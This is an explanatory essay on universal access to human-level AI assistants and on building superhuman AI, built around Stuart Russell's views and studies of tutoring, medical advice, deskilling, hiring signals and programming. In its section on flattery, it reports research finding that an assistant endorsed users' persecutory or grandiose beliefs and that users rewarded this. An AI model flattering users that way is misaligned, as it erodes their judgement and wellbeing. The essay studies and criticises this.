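# Should every person have a human-level AI assistant, and should we build AI more capable than people?

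## The two questions and what they ask

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines act intelligently. Since late 2022, its best-known products have been assistants, programs that answer questions, write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. As they have spread, two questions have become practical. Should every person have an assistant that does most intellectual work about as well as a competent person? And should anyone build systems more capable than people?

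Stuart Russell, a British-born professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, has repeatedly discussed both questions in public. He studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate at Stanford and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. According to TIME, the book's website lists 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries that use it. Russell spent the first half of his career advancing AI, then became preoccupied with what would happen if the field succeeded.

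### What Russell said

The hopeful version came first, when Russell and Lathan (2016) predicted in *Your Robot Personal Assistant Will Know When You’re Stressed, Tired Or Hungry* that most people would soon be able to afford a digital version of the human assistants who arrange chief executives' travel and appointments. They expected it to cost the price of a few lattes a month, roughly a thousandth of what a human assistant costs, and to have access to the user's messages, finances, calendar and even bedroom thermostat. Their condition was that it would have to act in the user's best interests, "once it figures out what those are". (Corinna Lathan founded the research company AnthroTronix. Scientific American ran the same article as *Open AI Ecosystem Portends a Personal Assistant for Everyone* (2016) with only the World Economic Forum in the byline, but lists it on Russell's author page,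 and the reprint on General Electric's website credits both writers.)

The timing was optimistic. In remarks that the Carnegie Council (2020) published that February, Russell still said that phone assistants could turn a question into a search query but could not really hold a conversation. He guessed that the field would work out language in the 2020s.

By 2022 Russell was presenting the same prospect more pessimistically. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), a video interview, he imagined a technology that makes a twin of every person on Earth, more cheerful than the original and willing to work for nothing. He asked how many people would keep their jobs, and answered zero. The twin is very nearly a human-level assistant for everybody, but his story tacitly gives it to the employer, whereas the 2016 article gave the assistant to the user.

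Russell spoke to the World Economic Forum again for an episode of its podcast Radio Davos that aired in August 2023. He said that the release of chatbots had added "hundreds of millions or billions of human-sized intellects" to the world, and that the effects were very hard to predict because nothing like it had happened before. His closest comparison was an isolated civilisation that sees ships full of colonists appear on the horizon. He called the systems "human-sized" because he thought their impact was comparable to that of human minds, though they were very different from human minds in other ways. He also said that they were not, as far as anyone could tell, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant kind of intellectual work.

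He said companies should not build AGI unless they already have a way to keep control of it, because people would have to hold power indefinitely over something more powerful than themselves. Going ahead without a way to control it, he said, would be like generating nuclear energy from uncontained explosions because nobody had worked out how to build the reactor vessel.

Russell did not explicitly ask in that interview whether everyone should have such a system. The question follows from his remark, but it comes late, because companies had already released the systems to the public. He described a related worry to CNN in May 2023, that people who depend on capable machines may lose the incentive to learn anything, which he called "another form of catastrophe". In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, an interview from early 2026, he asked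 both how people could keep power over AGI and, if they managed that, what purpose a human life would then have.

### From predicting words to running errands

Today's assistants rest on large language models. A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is, and so which word will probably come next. After "happy", for example, "birthday" is much more likely than "under". Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, traced such models to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who began to study them in 1913. Modern models work on a much larger scale. A model that counts pairs of words produces text that hardly resembles English. One that looks back three words writes fairly grammatical sentences that wander from topic to topic. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the Senate looked back about 3,000 words, and its output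 was very coherent.

Engineers build such a model by taking a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and having a computer adjust them slightly, again and again, until the network predicts the next word well. Russell, describing this for CNN, compared the network to a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion links that can each be tuned. He put the training text at 20 or 30 trillion words. Because nobody writes rules for what the network should say, its makers can describe how they produced it and still not know how it works.

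The raw network imitates its sources, including the worst of them, and is no more likely to answer a question than to follow it with another. Further training turns it into an assistant. In the procedure Russell described to the Senate, the developer first pays people to hold many thousands of conversations in pairs, with one person asking questions and the other playing a polite and helpful machine, and trains the network on the transcripts. Thousands of people then rank alternative answers for accuracy, courtesy and avoidance of dangerous topics. The system learns a measure of quality from these rankings and uses it to improve its answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes harmful answers rarer, but Russell added that it does not eliminate them.

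In *TI pioneer*, an interview that Estonia's public broadcaster ERR published in autumn 2026, Russell explained that newer models work through a problem before they reply, much as a chess player makes some moves at once but has to think about others.

An assistant becomes an agent when it can act. In the textbook sense, an agent is anything that acts on what it perceives, and Russell counts even a thermostat. He described the narrower current usage in early 2026 in an Indian Express interview by Sinha, *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*. In that usage, an agent sends an email itself where a chatbot would advise the user to send one, and it can also log on to a website to make a purchase, or trade shares. This bears on both questions because an agent may act without the person who stands between a chatbot's output and any effect on the world.

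### Human-level at what?

A human-level assistant is an AI system that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a competent person and acts on a user's behalf. A superhuman system, which many writers call superintelligence, is more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks. AGI falls between the two, and authors define it differently. Russell's Senate testimony defines it as a machine that matches or exceeds people "in every relevant dimension". *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, defines it as a system at least as good as humans across nearly all tasks.

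The difference between "most" and "every" is larger than it looks, because a machine that equals people even at what it does worst will already have passed them at a great deal else. Russell accepts this, and said on Radio Davos that AGI would almost certainly be more capable than humans. His warnings about AGI are therefore about superhuman systems, and they don't automatically apply to an assistant that is competent at most things.

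Ability also varies widely from task to task. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, and in 2023 Russell was struck that one could take a second or two to retell Cinderella in 26 words beginning with successive letters of the alphabet. Models of that generation also contradicted themselves on simple facts and invented newspaper articles. AI systems have since become much better at the tasks they do best. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell said they were already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors.

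High scores can mislead, however. Russell told the Senate about his own research group's work on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with a legal but unusual style of play that a human opponent would have handled easily. He concluded that apparently superhuman performance is sometimes an illusion, because a system may fail in situations unlike those it trained on. The result shows one way ability can fail, but it comes from a narrow program and doesn't show how often assistants fail like that. Still, anyone who hears that a system is "human-level" has reason to ask which tasks the speaker means and how much the test situations differed from those in training.

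### Using, owning and altering

"Access" can mean at least three things. People who use an assistant send requests to a model on a company's computers, and the company can watch, restrict or withdraw the service. People who own one have a copy that runs on their own hardware, so nobody can switch it off remotely. People who alter one change its weights, which changes how it behaves, including what it refuses to do.

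Open weights, the release of a model's learned numbers for anyone to download, give people the second and third together. In a well-known case in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot that rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientific American's *The AI Future Is Here* presented it as a welcome end to gatekeeping by large technology firms. Russell, by contrast, told ERR that within about a year open-weight models could become so capable that releasing them would be comparable to handing a weapon to billions of people. Users can remove the safeguards, he argued, and then ask for help with, say, a biological weapon. He proposes that manufacturers build a lock into the chips. This would separate owning a model from being free to alter it, since a person could have a copy but be unable to run a dangerous version.

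Universal access here means that every person can use an assistant, whether or not they can own or alter it. Use has spread very fast. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in the interview that aired the following August, Russell said hundreds of millions of people had tried it. That was still no more than about one in eight of the world's eight billion people, and trying a chatbot is much less than having a capable agent available every day. The 2016 forecast was more accurate about price than about timing, since people can now use a basic assistant for free.

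### Four pairs of answers

The two questions are logically independent. Everyone could have a human-level assistant without anyone building a more capable AI, and a laboratory could build an AI far more capable than people but give almost no one access to it. So there are four possible pairs of answers, and a reasonable person might hold any of them.

Someone who expects great benefits from intelligence of every kind, and who trusts engineers or markets to deal with the dangers as they appear, will say yes to both questions. Public figures who reject calls for restraint come closest to this view. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, from September 2026, Russell said he was disappointed with two of them: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had disagreed with a proposal to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and President Trump, who, according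 to Russell, considers the whole story of AI risk a hoax. Their positions have little to do with whether everyone should have an assistant, but they include no reason to stop at human level.

Giving everyone an assistant but not building superhuman systems probably appeals to most people at first. *Keep the Future Human* takes a similar position. It argues that large majorities of the public want slower, more careful development and do not want machines smarter than humans, and that society can have the benefits of AI without such machines. But the essay also opposes building AGI. Its argument allows for human-level assistants if "human-level" means competent at most tasks, as today's best assistants arguably are, but it rules out both human-level assistants and superhuman systems if the term means equal to people at nearly everything.

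The reverse combination, superhuman systems but no universal access, resembles how countries treat other dangerous technology. Many run nuclear reactors, but none proposes to put one in every home. A security official might want a very capable system, kept under guard, for medical research or defence, and still consider it reckless to give the whole population even a human-level agent, because fraudsters could direct it.

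A person who says no to both may have two fears, neither of which implies the other: that people will stop thinking for themselves, and that they will lose control of the machines.

Russell fits none of the four neatly, because he answers yes to both questions but attaches conditions. He welcomed the personal assistant, but on Radio Davos he objected to companies releasing poorly understood systems onto "unsuspecting people", and he wanted a licensed human to supervise any that give medical advice on serious illness. His conditions for superhuman systems are very strict. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he told fellow researchers to plan for AI that exceeds human capabilities, but argued that such AI is acceptable only if its makers can prove that it benefits people. He told NDTV that developers should face a barrier across the track, which they may pass only after demonstrating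 that a system is safe, as aircraft makers must. His position doesn't depend on AGI being close, since he told the Indian Express that the present push for AGI had about a 75 per cent chance of failing.

### The judgements in order

The two questions are logically independent, but they may be connected in practice. If work on good assistants leads to stronger systems whether or not anyone wants them, then a decision about access to assistants is partly a decision about building more capable AI. The order in which a reader makes the judgements therefore matters. Those about assistants come first because people can already observe some of the effects, and the question of whether development can stop links them to the judgements about more capable AI.

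1. Does an assistant leave its user better off, once one counts any skill and initiative that the user loses?
2. What changes when everybody has one, including effects that no single user would notice?
3. Whose interests should an assistant serve when its user's wishes conflict with those of other people or of the company that runs it?
4. Which abilities should be open to all, which only to vetted users, and who, if anyone, should be free to own or alter a model?
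5. Could development stop at human level if people wanted it to?
6. Why might more capable systems escape human control, and how strong are the reasons for expecting it?
7. Can engineers build a more capable system that accepts correction?
8. How do the possible gains weigh against the chance of catastrophe, and what does delay cost the people who would have benefited?
9. Who has the right to decide for everyone else, and could a decision not to build hold?

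## What an assistant does for the person who uses it, and what it costs them

The simplest argument for giving everyone an assistant is that expert help is scarce and expensive. A rich family can hire a tutor, ring a doctor it knows and pay a lawyer by the hour, but for most families the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a relative's guess or nothing. Russell himself made this argument in *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, a McKinsey conversation with James Manyika. He said that education is out of reach for hundreds of millions of people and that even fairly simple AI tutors had proved very effective. He expected human-level AI to do for schooling, construction and research what modern transport has done for travel, and called this "everything as a service". Two hundred years ago, he said, a journey to Australia took years and would probably have killed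 the traveller, whereas he could now arrange one with a few taps on his phone.

Researchers can test for some of an assistant's benefits and harms by giving one to randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who go without. The result depends a good deal on when they measure, because people may do better work while they have the assistant and worse work once it is gone. A trial that measures people only while they have the assistant would miss the later decline.

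### Tutoring in Benin City

The psychologist Benjamin Bloom (1984) found that pupils with their own tutor outperformed pupils in ordinary classes by an average of two standard deviations, which would put a typical tutored pupil ahead of about 98% of the others. Few education systems can afford such tutoring. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank working paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), tested whether a chatbot could provide some of the same benefit cheaply.

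The trial ran in June and July 2024 in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students, who are typically 15, could sign up for an after-school English programme, and about half did. A lottery gave places to 657, and the other 671 continued with ordinary lessons. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions, in which pairs of students shared a computer and wrote to Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prepared prompt telling the chatbot to tutor the students rather than give them answers, then went round the room keeping the pairs on task.

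At the end, both groups took a multiple-choice test with pencil and paper and no chatbot. The lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall and 0.24 higher in English. An effect of 0.24 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The winners also scored 0.21 higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered far more than the twelve sessions had. A review of education trials in poorer countries found a median effect of 0.10.

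This is good evidence that the students learned something they could use without the chatbot. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot was responsible, because the control group got no extra English lessons. A student who attended every session had 18 additional hours of English with a partner, a teacher and a prepared lesson, and the trial didn't test how much they would have learned in the same hours with a good workbook. Also, 36% of the lottery winners and half of the control group never took the final test. De Simone and colleagues estimated how badly this could distort the result and still found a positive effect. But leaving out the largest school halves the overall effect, to 0.16. Another team at the World Bank reproduced the calculations from the data, according to the bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025).

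The gains were larger among students who already did well and among those from better-off homes, and some of the poorer students had hardly used a computer before. The programme may therefore have helped nearly everyone while widening the gap between the top and the bottom. The paper also forecasts that a full school year of sessions would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. That forecast assumes the gains from six weeks would continue at the same rate for thirty-six, which is too weak a basis for an education ministry's budget.

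A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating what the model contributes. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints and no hints among 274 people working on maths problems. Those who had ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, while those without hints improved by less than 2%. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' was not statistically significant.

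### Where the medical knowledge gets lost

The case for access seems even stronger in medicine, because language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people at home can benefit from that knowledge. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions the patient ought to consider.

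Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all leading models at the time, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

Given the full text of each scenario, the models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

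The transcripts show why an accurate model helped so little. A model tested alone was given the whole scenario, but participants had to decide which parts of it to type. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, a relevant condition came up 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, so in roughly three in ten cases the user had no useful advice to weigh. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor would have asked questions and recovered some of these cases.

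The rest of the loss came from the models' replies and how people used them. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users chose among them hardly better than chance, and 38.7% of the conditions on their final lists were correct. Relevant conditions appeared in users' answers only about half as often as on their screens. Some people relied on the model's manner, and one explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

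The usual tests would not have revealed any of this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. The researchers also had a second language model play the patient, a common and cheap way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and how well they named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. Developers therefore have to test an assistant with members of the public to know whether it helps them.

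The trial is limited as evidence about universal access. Participants were paid a small amount to imagine having symptoms, most of the conditions were common, and the models date from 2024. Newer models will very likely score higher, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether the people using them would benefit. The control group also had the internet and lived in a country with a national health service, so the result is weak evidence of how an assistant would affect a villager two days' travel from a clinic. Whether the law should allow an unlicensed assistant to give such advice is a separate question.

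Medical training doesn't close the gap either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Doctors in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Professionals get much more out of AI when it does a narrower job. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists don't have to describe a patient to such a system or choose between several paragraphs of advice. Leaving aside its effect on the number of jobs, an assistant's value at work therefore depends heavily on how much of the problem the user has to put into words.

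### The enfeeblement argument

Even if developers fix all this, and the assistant asks good questions and gives advice anyone can follow, people may lose skill and initiative by handing their thinking over to machines. This is Russell's worry about enfeeblement, and it gets stronger as assistants improve.

Russell argues that civilisation has survived because people have learned how to run it, since a library can't perform surgery or operate a power station. Everyone who knows how to do these things eventually dies, so each generation has had to teach the next or lose what it knew. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this teaching and learning, or ten years for each of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. Keeping it going took no special foresight, because there was no alternative. Once machines can run a civilisation,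 people will no longer have a practical reason to spend ten years learning medicine, or to teach it.

Russell doubts that natural curiosity would fill the gap. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he pointed to children who survive abandonment in the wild. They have some survival skills, but they don't speak, write poetry or try to learn physics. He concluded that scientific curiosity grew out of thousands of years of culture. People need to work out, he said, what kind of culture produces adults who keep their "curiosity and autonomy and vigor".

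He illustrates the danger with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which he had already discussed with the podcaster Sam Harris (2016). In the story people live underground, each in a single room, and a vast Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. No one has a useful job. The Machine does what people built it to do for so many generations that they forget how it works and begin to worship it. When it breaks down, nobody can repair it, and they die.

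The claim about generations is hard to dispute, but the claim about curiosity is weaker than Russell makes it sound. Abandoned children lack parents, language and company as well as schools. Their fate shows that children need a culture, but not whether people would pass on a culture's knowledge without economic necessity. Chess suggests that they sometimes would, because people still spend years on the game even though computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s. But people play chess because they enjoy it. A civilisation that relied on enthusiasts might keep its mathematicians and poets and still lose the people who can maintain a sewage works.

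A trial can check whether people who can hand over their work learn less from it, and whether they lose what they already know. This would test the mechanism on a small scale, though no trial can follow people for several generations.

### What people can do once the help has gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that bears most directly on the first point, run at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. For the practice problems, one group had only textbooks and notes, and another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, drew on teachers' input and gave hints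 rather than direct answers. All three groups then took a test without AI.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base, a plain chatbot, scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues found that these pupils had tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the GPT Tutor group did about as well on the test as the textbook group.

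GPT Tutor's careful design avoided nearly all of the 17% fall, but it produced no extra learning, even though pupils more than doubled their practice scores. In Turkey everyone spent the sessions practising the same maths, so the comparison isolates the chatbot's effect. In the Nigerian trial, in Benin City, the control group had no extra sessions. The two results are compatible if most of the Nigerian gain came from additional hours of well-planned study, which the chatbot made it possible to offer without hiring a tutor for every pair. That would still be a benefit in a country with too few teachers, but a much smaller one for a pupil who already has good lessons.

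Adults at work show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, which is a problem because programmers who accept code from an AI have to be able to tell when it is wrong. The developers with the assistant also weren't significantly faster on average. Those who used it in ways that kept them thinking did learn, but they chose to use it that way and may have been keener learners to begin with. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper from April 2026, reports an effect on initiative as well as skill, and initiative is closer to what Russell fears losing.

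In all these cases people failed to acquire a skill. The best-known evidence that they can also lose one they already have comes from colonoscopy. Doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A good measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experience to protect doctors, but that even highly skilled ones seemed to be affected.

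The Polish doctors, however, still used the AI for some examinations, chosen at random, so they were switching back and forth during the same months. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors lose the AI completely. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last phases did not differ significantly. Among the experienced doctors, the share barely changed across the three phases,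 at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That is plausible, since a doctor who expects a box to appear around each polyp may search less actively. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a lasting loss. For the less experienced doctors, about 17 months separated the first phase from the last, long enough for ordinary practice to make up for some decline. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial also had only 13 doctors, of whom six got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed the same. The Polish study only compares two periods, and something other than the AI may have changed between them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*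 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence in the other direction. It compared six endoscopists in Poland and found that those who had trained with AI later got better results.

The evidence that assistants keep people from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that they destroy what people have learned. Failure to learn is also the more worrying problem for Russell's argument, because adults who trained before they had an assistant can probably recover most of what they lose, while someone who grew up with one may never have learned it.

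### Writing and calculators

People have had such fears before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful and let them seem wise when they are not. Parents and teachers later said much the same about pocket calculators, yet few people now would give up either calculators or writing.

It is roughly true that people who came to rely on books and calculators lost a minor skill and gained more important ones, but this depends on what the tool leaves for the person to do. A reader still has to follow an argument, and someone with a calculator has to know which numbers to divide by which. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so it does little harm if users can't check their answers. Assistants do make mistakes, and someone who never learned to judge an argument can't tell when an assistant's argument is bad.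 Bastani and colleagues cite assistants' mistakes as a reason why people who use them need to keep learning.

Today's assistants still leave their users plenty of thinking to do, and in that respect the comparison with calculators holds better than pessimists allow. Bean's participants had to describe the problem and choose among the answers, much as someone with a calculator has to set up the sum, and they did both badly. The comparison will weaken as assistants improve, because a good one will ask the questions itself, pick the best answer and, if it is an agent, carry it out. A more useful precedent is the way many schools let children use calculators freely only after they have learned arithmetic. These schools accept that the machine will do most of the sums in adult life, but still make sure that the user understands what it is doing.

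### Flattery and company

An assistant can also affect what its users believe about themselves and how they treat other people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, broadly meaning that the assistant takes over beliefs, judgements or decisions that should be the user's own. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them or that they had some grand identity. In others, it passed definite moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account. It also wrote entire personal messages on sensitive matters, which users appeared to send word for word.

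Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was substantially higher when people talked about relationships and how to live. At a rate just under one in a thousand, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 100,000 severe cases daily. The study measured the potential for harm in what people and Claude wrote, but didn't follow users to see how their lives went. It also found that the problem had become more common over time, which could reflect changes in the assistant, in its users or in what they bring to it.

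Its most troubling finding is that users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for disempowerment. If the human rankings that developers use in training reward an assistant for agreeing that a user's sister is a monster, training will produce more such agreement, even if no one at the company wants it. Sharma and colleagues describe a possible tension between what users like in the short term and what strengthens them over time. Their caution is reasonable, since people may have other reasons to like those conversations. But the finding does mean that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant is good for them.

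Emotional reliance is harder to measure, because people who use chatbots may already be lonely. In March 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. Voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. But the researchers did not control how much anyone used the chatbot, so this correlation doesn't show whether chatbots isolate people or isolated people turn to chatbots.

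Russell also objects to machines as company. When Manyika suggested that automated systems might show empathy better than people, Russell replied that a machine can only simulate it, and that part of what he values is that the other person actually cares. A user who knows this and still prefers the chatbot at three in the morning isn't making an obvious mistake, but the objection becomes serious when the chatbot replaces friends.

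### What better design can fix

Engineers can remove or reduce several of these harms. A medical assistant could ask its user questions, as a doctor does, and make fewer suggestions. An assistant for pupils could withhold answers. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, found that AI could help them manage their own learning when strict rules stopped it from giving answers and made it focus on strategy and reflection. Developers can also stop rewarding flattery, if they are willing to accept lower ratings.

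A more powerful model doesn't by itself help students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-4 and those who used the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. One explanation it offers is that the coursework rarely needed the extra ability.

People get good at a task by doing it, so one drawback of delegating a task to an assistant is that the user misses that practice. GPT Tutor avoided this problem by not doing the work for its users. A pupil in a maths lesson may put up with that, but most adults, such as an accountant with a tax return due at midnight, want an assistant to do the work. The pupil will also have the ordinary version on a phone at home. As long as people can choose an assistant that does everything they ask, a safer design protects only those who choose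 it or have a teacher who chooses it for them.

Giving up a skill to an assistant is often worthwhile, because nobody needs every skill, and people already leave plumbing and dentistry to others without feeling diminished. Delegation is a bad choice when the user will have to check the assistant's work or manage without it. The students in Benin City lost their connection or electricity often enough that the researchers listed both as common problems. Delegation is also a bad choice for someone who has never learned the skill and will need it to learn others, so an assistant that suits a fifty-year-old accountant can be a poor choice for a trainee.

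Teachers are another group whose skill matters to others, and Russell's argument depends on them. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft released in June 2026 and not yet peer reviewed, reports on an experiment that, according to FutureEd, took place in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the study of Turkish maths pupils, thinks that teachers may be using AI to produce homework, lecture notes and lesson plans with very little involvement, and that the quality suffers. If he is right, teachers save an evening's work, but pupils who may never have used the assistant get worse teaching materials.

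## What changes when everybody has one

A job applicant whose assistant writes excellent letters has an advantage until all the other applicants have one too. Then every letter is excellent, and the employer is no better able to choose among them. Some of an assistant's help loses its value in this way as other people get it. In other cases the help is real, but the extra work has to wait for a later step that people still do by hand, or one user's gain is another person's loss. A trial that compares users with non-users therefore can't show what would happen in a country where everyone has an assistant.

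### Letters that anyone can write

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can reveal ability. If a task is easier for able people, they will choose to do more of it, and an employer who sees the result can guess who is able. A cover letter written for a specific job can work this way, even if the employer learns little from its content.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. They had a language model judge how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before chatbots spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who sent tailored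 proposals were also more likely to finish the job. Once chatbots were common, employers would pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects hiring by building a mathematical model of the market before chatbots and then removing the proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. A worker's reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had to choose largely on price, and more able workers tend to charge more. Average wages fell by 5%, but the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, so the main effect was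 to move work from more able people to less able ones.

That is a simulation of a market in which letters have become useless. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same platform after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a button that wrote the letter for them. Workers used it for about one letter in six. Those with access wrote more closely tailored letters, and their chance of hearing back from an employer rose by about 5%, though the second result is statistically fragile. The weakest letter-writers improved the most. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so workers who still put time into a letter got less credit for it.

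Employers quickly came to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. If Galdin and Silbert are right that visible characteristics reveal little about ability, this was a poor substitute. But Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed or how much workers earned. Their data end in September 2023, when many workers were still writing their own letters, so the study may have missed slower effects. Newcomers have the most to lose because they have no work history to show.

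A market can make applications scarce again without requiring people to write them by hand. Freelancer.com let free members make six bids a month, and someone with only six bids has to choose jobs carefully. An employer who receives one of those bids can infer at least that the worker preferred this job to others. But the platform also sold larger allowances, up to 100 bids a month for $8.95, so workers could pay to be much less selective. The average job in the study attracted about 51 bids.

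### More code, not much more software

Programming shows what happens when an assistant speeds up one of several stages in a job. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a "commit", then groups related commits into a "pull request" for colleagues to check before the changes join the main program. From time to time the team packages the program as a release that people can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share their work. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Over four years the tools had gone from completing a line of code to working alone on a whole task. Developers who had adopted every generation produced the following, as a multiple of what they would otherwise have produced:

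| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

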